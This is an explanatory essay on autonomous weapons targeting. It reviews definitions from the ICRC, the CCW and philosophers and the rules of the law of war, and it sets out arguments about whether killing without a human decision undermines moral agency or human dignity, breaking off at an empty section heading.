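# Autonomous targeting, human moral agency and human dignity

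## What autonomous targeting is and what is asked of it

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. This process is called autonomous targeting. The weapon's sensors scan an area, its software or mechanism compares the readings with a stored description of a target, and a match triggers an attack. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. Governments have debated them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In November 2026, the governments gave their experts two more years to work on rules, the Turkish news site Anews reported.

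Part of that debate is moral. Many people hold that a human must make any decision to kill, and that a person killed because a machine selected him is wronged even if he was a lawful target. By 2018 more than thirty states had raised ethical concerns about handing life-and-death decisions to machines, according to *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC is a humanitarian organisation with a mandate to uphold the law of war, and its definition of these weapons is among the most widely shared.

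### One engagement, from activation to attack

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper written for the governments in the debate, gives the current version of that definition. It covers weapons that themselves select a target and apply force to it. It excludes weapons that only steer themselves or hold their aim on a target a person has already picked, as well as computer tools that recommend targets to a human who then decides.

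Suppose a commander wants to stop enemy armour from crossing a valley. She has a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds something to strike. Its software holds a target profile, a general description that triggers an attack when sensor data fit it. For a certain type of armoured vehicle, the profile might combine a shape, a heat signature and a speed. The commander sets the operating window, which is the area and period in which the weapon may attack, perhaps twenty square kilometres and the next forty minutes. She then launches the munition. This step is called activation, and it is the last human act before the weapon selects and attacks a target by itself. When a vehicle comes out of a wood and the sensor readings fit the profile, the munition dives at it without anyone having approved that particular strike.

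When the commander launched the weapon, she knew what type of vehicle would trigger it, roughly where, and within what period. She did not know which vehicle it would be, on which road or at what minute. In its 2018 report, the ICRC treats this ignorance as part of what makes a weapon autonomous: the user gives the weapon a target description, an area and a period, whereas the user of an ordinary weapon chooses a specific vehicle at a specific place and time.

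The pilot of a remotely piloted drone, by contrast, watches the same vehicle on a screen, picks it out and fires. He may sit much farther from the valley than the commander does, and his aircraft may fly most of the route by itself, but a human has still chosen this target at this moment. Autonomy in the relevant sense therefore has little to do with distance or with whether anyone is aboard the aircraft. The pilot has a specific intention to attack this vehicle, while the commander has only a general intention to attack whatever fits the description within the window.

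A weapon under human supervision is also autonomous if it attacks when the operator does nothing. Many existing systems work this way, with an operator who watches and can cancel an attack. In missile defence, the operator may have no real chance to act, because the designers built the weapon to fire faster than a person can react. After a mistaken shot, the operator can at most prevent the next one.

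So far, armed forces have used autonomous weapons much more narrowly than the definition allows. According to the ICRC, they typically use these weapons against missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present. Many are fixed in place, and a human supervises almost all of them in real time. Landmines are the main exception, and they have done enough harm that many states have banned anti-personnel mines. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening as militaries take an interest in swarms, loitering munitions that search for something to attack, and a wider range of targets.

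### Autonomy and artificial intelligence

Landmines also show that autonomy and artificial intelligence are separate properties. A mine has little or no software, but the person who lays it does not know who or what will set it off, or when. The US Defense Department's law-of-war manual, which the ICRC cites, therefore allows that mines may count as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Conversely, a headquarters may use an advanced AI model to propose targets from surveillance images while an officer decides on each one. This system is not an autonomous weapon, though the officer's approval adds little if he approves every proposal without checking it.

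AI affects how well users can foresee what a weapon will do. A mine's trigger is easy to understand, but a machine-learning system, which developers train on examples instead of writing out its rules, may classify objects in ways that nobody can reconstruct. Some of these systems also keep changing after activation. The ICRC considers a weapon unlawful if its user cannot understand, predict or explain its output, and compares using such a weapon to firing blind.

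The word "autonomous" can also cause confusion. In moral philosophy, an autonomous being governs itself and can answer for its choices, whereas engineers call a machine autonomous if it carries out a task without someone directing each step. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) insist on this difference and conclude that existing machines execute processes but do not make decisions in any morally relevant sense. If they are right, "the machine decided to kill him" is literally false of every existing weapon. The complaint behind that phrase may still be valid, but it has to be restated as the complaint that no human being made a decision about that particular person.

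### Why the definition stays in dispute

Lundgren and Wood wrote their paper, a draft of November 2026, because a decade of talks had not produced one accepted definition. They sort the existing ones into two camps. What they call the standard view is the functional definition of the ICRC, the US Defense Department and the advocacy group Human Rights Watch. They find it too broad to be useful for most purposes. It takes in landmines, missile interceptors and purely mechanical devices. Read literally it takes in attack dogs, and perhaps a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and "engages" them with propaganda. (The chatbot is a weak example. The ICRC's version requires the application of force, and a post on social media applies none.)

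The rival view, which Lundgren and Wood call demanding, reserves the term for more capable machines. Britain's defence ministry once required a system that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", and on that basis said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood object that such a definition serves a political aim, since almost nothing can satisfy it. They have a different objection to the 2022 definition by the philosophers Taddeo and Blanchard, which describes an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon that rewrites its own workings in the field could never pass legal review, so this definition would settle in advance that autonomous weapons should be banned. A definition should not settle that question, but the objection seems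 too strong here. Taddeo and Blanchard make the rewriting of rules optional, and a machine changes an internal state whenever it updates its estimate of its own position.

Lundgren and Wood propose a compromise. Their base definition covers machine-based weapon systems that, once activated and working properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. A lawyer or an engineer then adds the details their purpose requires, such as the degree of autonomy, which functions have it, and whether the targets are people or objects.

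Governments have meanwhile agreed on a working description of their own, in a report that the CCW's expert group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon by what it is capable of doing, whatever its designers intended. Lundgren and Wood think this too broad as well, because an interceptor built only to destroy missiles can kill people with falling debris. In the closing negotiations, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's Chair drew a distinction that matters for the moral question. Attackers may themselves determine a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified, or the system may determine what to strike within a category. A weapon that works through a category counts as autonomous, even if humans defined the category.

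The broad definition is better for a question about human decisions because it isolates the feature at issue, the absence of a human choice between activation and attack, without assuming that this absence is ever wrong. It also means that anyone who says every killing needs a human decision about the victim must apply that claim to mines as well as to learning machines.

### What the law requires

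International humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war, already applies to these weapons. Four of its rules matter most.

- Distinction: attackers must direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilians, unless and for as long as those civilians take a direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality: nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm to be expected is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
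- Precaution: those who plan or decide on an attack must take all feasible steps to spare civilians.
- Protection of those *hors de combat* (out of the fight): nobody may attack a fighter who has surrendered, whom the enemy has captured, or whom wounds or illness have left defenceless.

These duties bind the people who use weapons, because a weapon itself cannot obey or break the law. Since the user of an autonomous weapon makes no choice after activating it, the ICRC concludes that she must judge in advance every strike that might occur while it operates, whatever triggers it, and must allow for any change she can reasonably foresee. In the valley, that means asking before launch whether a farmer's tractor could fit the target profile, whether refugees might take the same road within forty minutes, and what destroying one more vehicle would still be worth by then. She can answer such questions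 when the operating window is small and the target is distinctive.

### The question that remains

Suppose the user has met all these duties, and two enemy soldiers die on the same day. Both are lawful targets, neither has tried to surrender, and no civilian is harmed. A drone pilot saw the first soldier and fired. A weapon that a commander had activated half an hour earlier killed the second because he matched its target profile. Was the second death wrong in any way that the first was not?

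In 2018 the ICRC asked whether machine processes may replace human decisions on the use of force "irrespective of compliance with international law". One might object that replacing those decisions could never comply with the law, because the law itself requires human judgement in context, as the ICRC says. But the commander did make a judgement, earlier and about a class of targets. The question is whether that kind of judgement is morally enough when a particular man dies as a result.

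The same 2018 report divides the objections to autonomous weapons into those that rest on the limits of technology and those that do not. Much confusion comes from failing to separate them. In a 2011 survey that the ICRC cites, Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos found 81 per cent of respondents against autonomous weapons and 53 per cent against remotely controlled drones. Their main reasons were that humans must keep responsibility, that the technology might fail and hurt civilians, and that humans should always make life-or-death decisions. Better engineering could address the worry about failure, but it is hard to see how it could address the belief that humans should make the decision.

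The limits of current technology are a serious objection to autonomous weapons and a good reason to restrict present ones. Sensors may fail to distinguish a soldier who is laying down his rifle from one who is about to shoulder it. An enemy may hack the weapon or feed it false signals, and software that performed well in tests may fail in smoke or snow. But these objections weaken as machines improve. Someone whose only complaint is that machines make more deadly mistakes than soldiers would have to prefer the machine once it made fewer. Defenders of autonomous weapons expect them to become more precise and kill fewer civilians. The ICRC answered in 2018 that such claims lacked supporting evidence and depended heavily on the circumstances of use.

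The objections that would hold even if the technology worked perfectly concern how the killing comes about. One is that autonomous targeting removes human agency from the decision, so nobody can give a reason why a particular person had to die at that time and place. Another is that it offends human dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, said people become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". The ICRC also lists the growing distance between soldiers and the battlefield, but this is a weaker reason to single out autonomy, since drone pilots are far away too.

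Some worries concern both the limits of current technology and the nature of autonomous weapons. The most important is uncertainty. The commander cannot be sure that the software won't mistake a bus for a troop carrier, though better engineering can reduce that risk. She also does not know *which* troop carrier her weapon will strike, and no improvement in sensors can change this, because it follows from what an autonomous weapon is. Worries about recognising surrender are harder to classify. The ICRC maintains that only humans can reliably read such gestures in context, and notes that states disagree even about the white flag, which France and Belgium take as surrender and the United States and Canada as a wish to talk. Better cameras will not resolve that disagreement, but a human soldier faces the same ambiguity, and whether a machine could one day handle it as well as he does depends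 on the technology.

Some evidence suggests that people's unease does not depend on bad outcomes. A 2017 survey of the American public and Dutch defence ministry staff, also in the ICRC's report, compared autonomous weapons with human-operated drones that produced the same consequences. A lack of respect for human dignity was among the main objections, although the defence staff rated the two kinds of weapon equally fair. Such answers show that the intuition is common among soldiers as well as civilians, but not whether it is correct. To defend it, an objector has to show that the way the target was selected is wrong even if the same man dies and nobody else is hurt.

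## What moral agency adds to a decision to kill

A drone pilot or an autonomous weapon could kill the same man with the same missile. If the killing is morally better when the pilot does it, he must contribute something besides accuracy. Critics of autonomous weapons usually say that he contributes moral agency, the capacity to act on moral reasons, to choose otherwise and to answer for the choice.

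A falling rock that kills a man merely causes his death, whereas a loitering munition also reacts to its surroundings and changes course accordingly. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, the political philosopher Leveringhaus (2022) calls this artificial agency. Unlike the munition, a soldier can recognise that his target is a person, treat that as a reason to hold his fire, and justify himself afterwards to a court or to his own conscience.

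Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, describes autonomy as a spectrum, with landmines at one end and, at the other, beings with free will who are responsible for what they do. A more complex weapon is further along the spectrum and harder to predict, but a weapon can be hard to predict without making choices. Some writers think machines could one day reach the far end. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in the online AI magazine The Gradient, argues that military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so useful ones would have to understand and respond to blame. Most of the philosophical debate is about machines that cannot do this.

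Two soldiers can serve as test cases for what moral agency adds to a decision to kill. The first fires whenever his sergeant tells him to and never thinks about the man he is shooting at. The second is George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. One day an enemy soldier, a lawful target, jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but he held his fire partly because of the trousers. He wrote that he had come to shoot at Fascists, and "a man who is holding up his trousers isn't a 'Fascist'".

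### Can software replace moral judgement?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist and one of the most prominent advocates of autonomous weapons, thinks engineers could build much of the missing judgement into the machine. His "ethical governor" is software that checks an attack against the laws of war before the weapon carries it out, and blocks the attack if it would break them. Arkin adds that a machine would feel no fear or anger and could accept more risk than a soldier in order to be sure of its target. (His further claim that fewer people would die is a separate matter.)

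Sparrow replies that Arkin mistakes ethics for a set of clear rules, ranked to settle any conflict between them. Philosophers have proposed such systems, but Sparrow regards them as simplified accounts of the much messier judgements that well-informed people make about particular cases. Even applying these systems takes judgement. Someone who wants to bring about the best consequences has to predict them, decide when to stop tracing them, and compare the value of different outcomes. A follower of Kant has to work out which principles apply to the situation and which one prevails when two conflict.

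Sparrow's deeper objection is that a machine would not understand why murder is a great evil, even if it could correctly distinguish murder from other killing. Intentionally killing a person is murder unless, for instance, both people are combatants in a war or the killer is defending himself. To tell the difference, a machine would have to apply concepts such as intention, rights and justice. According to Sparrow, understanding why murder is a great evil depends on the place murder has among people's other moral and emotional responses, which no rule captures.

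Arkin also suggests that an operator could watch the software's ethical reasoning and step in when it is about to go wrong. Others have proposed weapons that contact a human whenever they meet a case their programming cannot resolve. Sparrow points out that such a weapon would lose its speed and its ability to work without a radio link. The proposal would also fail in the cases that matter most, because recognising that a case is hard takes the same judgement as resolving it. Software that mistakes an unconscious soldier for one lying in ambush will not contact a human, since nothing in its readings marks the case as doubtful.

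Sparrow is right that a governor would not turn a weapon into a moral agent, but Arkin's argument does not require it to. A rule against firing near a hospital prevents some wrongful attacks whether or not the software understands what a hospital is. Sparrow himself accepts that machines can reliably tell military from civilian objects in restricted settings such as anti-submarine warfare. In those settings, people have done most of the moral thinking beforehand, and the software enforces what they decided.

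*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) raises similar doubts about rules. It defends the common aversion to autonomous weapons with two objections. The first is that robots cannot replicate human moral judgement, because it requires abilities that no list of rules can replace, such as moral imagination or perceiving a fact *as* a moral consideration. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) also find it plausible that robots will lack capacities that human moral decisions need, such as empathy.

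Machine learning weakens this first objection. Nobody has written down complete rules for recognising a face, yet systems trained on examples recognise faces well. A system trained on enough human verdicts about when to fire might come to match them without anyone reducing morality to rules. Purves and colleagues intend their second objection to hold even if a machine matches human verdicts.

### Killing for the right reasons

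Suppose a machine picked exactly the targets that a conscientious soldier would pick. Purves and colleagues hold that something would still be missing. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Anyone who decides to kill ought to do so for the right reasons, for example because the target is a combatant who threatens other people's lives.
2. Acting for a reason takes more than doing what the reason recommends. The agent has to see it as a reason and be moved by it.
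3. A machine can match sensor data to a target profile, but it cannot see anything as a reason.
4. So a machine that decides to kill never does so for the right reasons, even when good reasons exist.

The first premise is the most open to doubt. Leveringhaus distinguishes two traditions in the ethics of killing. In one, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, the focus is on the killer's intentions. In the other, it is on whether the target has made himself liable to attack, for instance by posing an unjust threat. On the second view, it makes no difference to a liable target whether his killer had good reasons, bad ones or none. Even if the premise is true, the conclusion is only that the killing is defective in one respect, and it might still be justified overall.

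The obedient soldier is a harder case for the objection that autonomous weapons don't kill for the right reasons. He doesn't either, because he fires only when his sergeant orders him to. If that makes his killings defective too, then the defect is common in war and autonomous weapons did not introduce it. If instead the sergeant's reasons are good enough for both of them, then the reasons of the commander who launches an autonomous weapon might be good enough as well.

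Purves and colleagues could reply that the soldier is at least able to act for the right reasons, so others can blame him for not thinking, whereas blaming a munition would be absurd. This difference is real, but relying on it shifts the argument from a person's reasons for killing to his capacities, whether or not he uses them.

Orwell's case fits the argument better. He did not shoot an enemy soldier who was holding up his trousers as he ran. He treated this detail as morally significant, although the rules of war do not mention it. His decision depended on the ability to perceive a fact as a moral consideration.

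### The freedom not to fire

Leveringhaus bases his own argument on the kind of restraint that Orwell showed. Killing a lawful target is rarely desirable even when it is permissible, and soldiers have often declined to fire at the enemy, even under orders. They can do this because a human at the point of attack can still revise the decision to kill, perhaps out of pity, empathy or mercy. An autonomous weapon cannot, since it attacks once it has selected a target. Armed forces that replace the human with the weapon therefore lose something of moral value.

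Leveringhaus does not claim that the dead man had a right to live or that the weapon violated his dignity. This makes the argument easier to accept but limits what it can prove. Someone who believes dignity is inviolable will not trade it for any number of lives, whereas Leveringhaus allows that saving enough lives could outweigh the loss of human agency. He puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the weapons. Cantrell (2019), in *Arguments for Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, likewise concludes that concerns about agency support regulating these weapons but not banning them.

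The obedient soldier has this freedom too, in the sense that he could refuse. But if nothing would ever move him to refuse, his enemy is no safer from him than from the munition. The freedom is worth much to the enemy only if soldiers refuse reasonably often. The same freedom also lets a soldier murder a prisoner. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller makes this point against appeals to compassion, arguing that anyone who counts the lives soldiers spare must also count the civilians they kill on purpose.

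Critics may also object that modern weapons removed most opportunities for mercy long before autonomous weapons existed. A bomber pilot at 15,000 feet, for example, cannot see the details that might move him to spare someone. Leveringhaus answers that the pilot still has to decide whether to press the button. But he admits that the difference between autonomous and established weapons shrinks when an operator has almost no chance to override the weapon. He concludes that some established weapons are morally worse than people assume.

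The user of an autonomous weapon keeps some of this freedom. The commander in the valley can decide not to launch, and with some weapons she can call off the attack. She gives up the chance to respond to things she learns too late or never sees. The crew of an armoured vehicle are still lawful targets when they stop to bathe in a stream. A drone pilot who saw them might leave them alone, but the munition will attack the vehicle anyway.

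### A weapon programmed to obey

The international lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, also start from Orwell's story, which they take from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could follow the law as well as soldiers do, or better. Their worry is that such weapons would do nothing except follow it. The argument goes as follows:

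1. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but never require them. The soldier, or someone above him in the chain of command, always has the choice not to attack.
2. Human dignity includes having some control over one's own life story. For that, people must be able to say no, and must be able to believe that others can say no as well.
3. An autonomous weapon without human control uses force whenever its program allows, so neither its user nor its target can hope for a last-minute change of heart.
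4. Using such a weapon therefore takes away part of the dignity of both.

Shany and Shereshevsky also fear that, in practice, wars could become far more destructive without anyone breaking a rule. Soldiers now use only some of the force that the law permits, but weapons that attacked every lawful target they found would turn the permission to attack into something like an order.

Shany and Shereshevsky, unlike Leveringhaus, put little weight on why a soldier holds back. He may act from mercy or on a whim, because what matters to them is that the outcome remains open. This seems wrong. If a munition's software spared one target in ten at random, the outcome would also be open, and a man in its path would have some grounds for hope, but hardly anyone would think that sparing targets at random restored his dignity. If choice matters here, it must be because a person makes it.

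Shany and Shereshevsky accept that an obedient soldier has moral agency, since they require only the formal ability to choose. Courts hold soldiers criminally responsible even when comrades and superiors have put them under heavy pressure, so the law already assumes that such soldiers have a choice. They apply the same standard to an officer who approves targets that a computer recommends. He keeps his agency even if he defers to the computer, because he could still say no. But this makes the requirement very easy to satisfy, since an officer who approved every target without checking any would meet it.

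Design could partly address the fear of unlimited lawful force. A commander can set a target profile much narrower than the law requires, for example by including only vehicles that are moving towards a certain bridge. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a weapon built to show restraint would weaken their argument from the law's permissiveness, though they see few signs that states plan to build one. They are less sure that it would answer their argument about choice, because programmers would have scripted the restraint too. Orwell spared the half-dressed soldier because he noticed something that nobody had thought to put in a rule. Engineers could now add a rule against shooting half-dressed men, but their rules would probably still omit the next reason for mercy.

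Shany and Shereshevsky, like Leveringhaus, do not treat their argument as absolute. They accept that a weapon that greatly reduced harm might justify the loss of choice, but they want its advocates to make a strong case first.

### Does the weapon decide?

All of these arguments compare a soldier with a weapon, as if the weapon had taken over the soldier's job of deciding. That comparison may be mistaken. National Review's *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War* updates the old slogan that guns don't kill people, people do, to "AI should not kill enemies; soldiers should". But if the old slogan is also true of autonomous weapons, it needs no update. The commander kills the men in the armoured vehicle, and the munition is her means of doing it.

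Sparrow thinks this is often the more plausible description. The commander doesn't know whom she will kill, but neither does someone who lays a mine, and people still say he kills his victims. Sparrow also notes that the more advocates praise an autonomous weapon's ability to make complex decisions without human input, the harder it is to believe that the weapon merely carries out its user's intention. Even a machine that is not a moral agent might have enough agency, or a good enough imitation of it, to come between the user and the killing.

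Leveringhaus divides the decision to kill into two choices. In his example, a programmer called Tam makes the "macro-choice" by setting a weapon to attack enemy combatants. The weapon then attacks one combatant rather than two others, and perhaps nobody can find out why. Leveringhaus calls this the "micro-choice" and thinks it doesn't matter much, because soldiers in war often die simply for being in the wrong place at the wrong time.

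Whether he is right depends on how much the macro-choice left open. People delegate only the *execution* of a task if they have already settled every question that matters, and they delegate the *decision* if any such question is still open. Suppose an officer identifies an enemy gun battery and sends a munition to destroy it. She has delegated execution, since the munition's route and angle of attack raise no moral question. If she sends it to attack any armed man in a town over the coming week, she leaves many moral questions open. A particular man may be a fighter, or he may carry a rifle as a matter of honour, as men do in many parts of the world. He may be wounded, or there may be children beside him. The software's output will settle each of these questions without anyone having considered them.

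The launch in the valley falls between these cases. The commander has decided that vehicles of a certain type should be destroyed, and little is likely to happen in forty minutes that would change her mind about any one of them. She is mostly delegating the execution of that decision. She leaves open mainly the chance of mercy and the small risk that something unforeseen makes an attack unlawful.

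The weapon does not decide, in the full moral sense, what its user leaves open. Only someone who has duties can violate them, and a machine that is not a moral agent has none. If the weapon alone had decided to kill a shopkeeper in that town, nobody would have wronged him, and his death would be bad luck, like a lightning strike. That can't be right. An officer who chose her targets by tossing a coin could not say afterwards that the coin had decided. She would have failed to decide something she had a duty to decide, and her victims would have a complaint against her.

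The same is true of a user who leaves too much to a weapon. The objection to autonomous targeting therefore still applies even if every such weapon is only a tool, but it becomes an objection to the user's conduct, including any failure to treat her victims with respect.

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that states should use autonomous weapons once these weapons follow the laws of war as well as the average human-operated system. Fewer people would then have to make life-and-death decisions, so fewer young soldiers would suffer psychological harm or carry the guilt of a wrongful killing. This psychological benefit may well be real, but if the weapon is only a means, the guilt for a wrongful killing passes to the commander who launched it, and she may bear it for deaths she never saw.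 The guilt would disappear altogether only if no human had made the decision, which is what the critics object to.

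## How killing without a human decision could violate dignity

A user who leaves too much to a weapon may wrong the people it kills, and critics usually call this wrong a violation of human dignity. In 2014, Germany told other governments that even in war nobody may turn human beings into "simple objects of machine action" (quoted in Lim 2019, *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*). The philosopher Peter Asaro holds that a human must review every use of lethal force, however well the machines perform.

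The claim that killing without a human decision violates dignity can mean at least three things. It can mean that the weapon's user treats the victim as an object, that nobody relates to the victim in the way people owe each other even as enemies, or that this way of killing is an insult, as spitting on a grave is. Writers often shift between these meanings, although an objection that refutes one may not refute the others.

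A single case can test all three. A soldier is asleep in the back of an armoured vehicle as it enters the valley. The commander's munition hits the vehicle, and he dies without waking. He is a lawful target, since the law of war does not protect combatants merely because they are asleep. He feels nothing, and he never learns what killed him or that such weapons exist. If his death violates his dignity, the violation cannot lie in anything he experienced.

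### Dignity as worth and dignity as rank

Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat writing in a personal capacity, distinguished two main conceptions of dignity in a post on the ICRC's blog. One treats dignity as a kind of worth. According to Immanuel Kant, human beings can recognise universal moral principles and act on them, and this capacity gives each of them a worth beyond any price. The other treats dignity as rank. In ancient Rome, *dignitas* was the deference owed to someone of high office or birth. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks dignity still means rank, but that the modern idea extends high rank to everyone, so that each person can now expect the respect once reserved for nobles.

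Pop argues that neither conception singles out autonomous weapons. If dignity is the worth of a being who can choose, killing that being destroys what has that worth, but a rifle does this as thoroughly as a loitering munition. If dignity is rank, being killed by something lower than a human might be an affront, but then a bear or a virus would also violate the dignity of the people it kills, which is hard to believe. She adds that critics would have to explain why an advanced AI must rank below humans, rather than assume it. She recommends that people stop using the concept of dignity in this debate until they agree on what it means.

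She is right that critics rarely explain how the violation comes about. But her objection about worth considers only what the victim loses. Suppose a guard shoots one prisoner after a fair trial and another because he drew the man's name from a hat. Both men lose their lives, but even someone who opposes all executions can see that the guard also wronged the second man by selecting him that way. So the way a killer chooses his victims can matter even when the loss is the same.

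A defender of dignity can also answer the example of the bear. A bear owes nobody deference, so it cannot withhold any, but a person who uses a bear to kill someone can. Roman courts sent convicts of low rank to the beasts and usually spared those of high rank that kind of death, because they thought it degrading. The offence came from the people who chose the method, and the defender can say the same of autonomous weapons, provided the complaint is about the user and not the machine.

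### The victim as an object

Heyns, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, starts from a point about rights. A combatant has lost his protection against attack, but he keeps his other rights, including the right to dignity. Permission to kill him is therefore not permission to kill him by any method whatever. From there, the argument that an autonomous weapon reduces him to an object has roughly this structure:

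1. Every person is a separate and irreplaceable individual, and others must treat him as one even when they may kill him.
2. Treating him as an individual requires that a human being consider whether to use force in his particular case.
3. When a fully autonomous weapon attacks him, nobody has considered his case. Its user approved a description before she could know the facts.
4. So the user treats him as an object that has to be destroyed.

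The roboticist Aaron Johnson and the philosopher Sidney Axinn reach the same conclusion more directly. In their view, anyone who programs a robot to kill treats a rational being "as if it were merely an object". Asaro puts the second premise in legal terms, arguing that human beings have no authority to use lethal force without applying their minds to it, and that they cannot delegate a power they do not have.

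Heyns supports the second premise with an analogy to the mandatory death penalty. Human rights lawyers widely think that a legislature violates the right to life if it requires judges to sentence to death everyone who meets certain criteria. If the death penalty is ever acceptable, a judge must consider the individual defendant and be free to choose another punishment. Like that legislature, the programmer and user of an autonomous weapon decide a person's fate in advance and in general terms. Heyns also doubts that people would accept computers as criminal judges, even if lawyers could not tell the computers' rulings from those of human judges.

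The analogy shows that killing people under a general rule can wrong them even when the rule picks the right people. But a judge has the accused in front of her, has time to consider, and must ask what this person deserves. None of that is true of someone who attacks an enemy column. As Heyns himself points out, the law of war lets commanders attack people because of their status or conduct and does not require them to identify individuals who pose an immediate threat. An infantryman who shoots a man for wearing an enemy uniform has not considered that man's individual case. If judging by category treats the victim as an object, then soldiers did this to each other long before they had autonomous weapons.

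Heyns requires deliberation somewhere in the chain of decisions that leads to an attack, but not separately for every shot. He accepts autonomous weapons under "meaningful human control", which he ties to humans being the real decision-makers and so able to answer for mistakes. He thinks such weapons might enhance dignity by giving people more control over the results of their actions. When a commander sends weapons into an area without civilians, Heyns regards the choice of area as an exercise of human control. The commander in the valley might therefore meet his requirement, since she chose the type of vehicle, the place and the time. Whether the sleeping soldier died as an object then depends on how much thought went into the launch, and the machine's selection of his vehicle does not settle the question by itself.

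Lim reduces the dignity argument to the claims that autonomous weapons always kill people disrespectfully and that killing someone disrespectfully is wrong. He says the first claim assumes what the weapons' critics have to prove. He quotes the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who asks why an instantly fatal shot from a machine must be worse than being bludgeoned or set on fire. To answer, critics need to name a capacity that soldiers have and machines lack, and show that killing without it is disrespectful.

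Lim considers emotion the natural candidate for what humans have and machines lack. Johnson and Axinn write that robots have no notion of sacrifice and cannot grasp how terrible it is to kill the wrong person. Lim replies that soldiers in the heat of battle seldom have time for such feelings either, and that feelings can make matters worse. He cites the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett on an American helicopter gunner who mistook a journalist's camera for a gun in Iraq in July 2007 and killed eleven unarmed people. Barrett thinks stress may have made the camera look threatening. Lim also sees no convincing reason why machines could never have emotions, and he expects AI programs to be able to reproduce any human capacity that someone describes well enough.

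These replies succeed against the view that dignity requires the killer to feel emotion. A soldier who weeps as he fires does not show more respect by weeping than one who stays calm. Lim's prediction about future machines is less useful, since a weapon that lacks a morally important capacity today still lacks it, even if later weapons have it. Acknowledgement is a better candidate than emotion for what dignity requires. The sleeping soldier's defenders want his killer to acknowledge that he is a person and might have had a right to be left alone, which people can do with or without strong feelings.

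### The relation between killer and killed

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel developed this idea in his 1972 essay "War and Massacre" to explain why some acts remain wrong in war even when they would produce better results. Sparrow, who builds his own case on the essay, takes from it a principle of respect, which requires that anything a person intentionally does to another be "aimed at him as a subject". The act must express an attitude to him and not just to the situation, and he should be able to recognise that attitude as directed at him.

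A principle of respect can permit killing when the attacker is responding to something the target is doing, as when a soldier shoots at a machine-gunner. If the soldier shot the gunner's daughter to make her father stop, he would be using her to change the situation, not responding to anything about her. According to Sparrow, this is why the legal rule of distinction has moral force. An attacker who asks whether someone is a combatant grants that the person might have a right not to be attacked, and so recognises that person's humanity.

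Sparrow's main argument against autonomous weapons applies the principle in four steps:

1. Killing someone in war is compatible with respect only if the killer stands in an interpersonal relation to him, which includes acknowledging what makes him liable to attack.
2. Only a moral agent can stand in such a relation.
3. An autonomous weapon is not a moral agent.
4. So if the weapon itself does the killing, the relation is missing, and the killing is disrespectful however accurate the weapon is.

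Sparrow thinks the argument is strongest in this form. If the weapon is the killer, there is no human attitude to examine, because nobody decided whether the soldier in the vehicle should live or die. The argument therefore doesn't depend on whether he was asleep or awake, whether anyone feels disgust at robots, or what the commander was thinking. Better software wouldn't answer the objection either, unless it turned the machine into a person.

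The difficulty is the condition that the weapon itself does the killing. If the munition is only the commander's means of killing, as present weapons seem to be, the relation that matters is between her and the soldier it kills. Sparrow concedes that this relation can exist even though she doesn't know who he is. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away and a soldier who lays mines probably don't know whom they will kill either. Unless cruise missiles and mines also make respect impossible, not knowing the victim's identity isn't enough to make respect impossible for the user of an autonomous weapon.

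The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* suggests that if it is wrong to treat people as mere means, it also seems wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat them. This sounds plausible only because of the word "decide". A rifle is also a mere means, and people don't think a rifleman insults his enemy by using one. Since an autonomous munition decides nothing in the full moral sense, the commander who uses it is still the person who treated the targeted soldier well or badly.

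Nagel's distinction between an attitude to a person and an attitude to a situation helps answer whether the commander respected the sleeping soldier. She wanted to stop the men who were driving through the valley to attack her side, and he was one of them. Her attitude was general, but it was directed at what he and his comrades were doing. The officer who sent her weapon after any armed man in a town may have had no attitude to a shopkeeper who happened to carry a rifle. She wanted the town cleared, and he was part of the situation. Applied to users, the principle therefore condemns some uses of autonomous weapons more clearly than others.

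The sleeping soldier also poses a problem for Nagel's demand that the victim be able to recognise the attitude directed at him, because a sleeping man cannot recognise it. Taken literally, the demand would rule out every ambush. It makes more sense to ask what someone could truthfully tell the victim if he were able to ask. The commander could tell the soldier that he was riding in a troop carrier towards positions her side had to hold. That answer would be about him, though he might hate it. The officer who attacked the town could tell the shopkeeper only that the sensor readings had matched.

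Sparrow thinks the relation could also fail where there is a "responsibility gap". Some philosophers fear such gaps, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for something an autonomous weapon does. Sparrow finds it implausible that a commander who launches a weapon in these circumstances acknowledges the humanity of the people it kills. But he suspects that a responsibility gap requires a richer kind of machine autonomy than he assumes in his argument about respect. He also expects some planned weapons to have no agency at all, so he needs a different argument for them.

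### Contempt by convention

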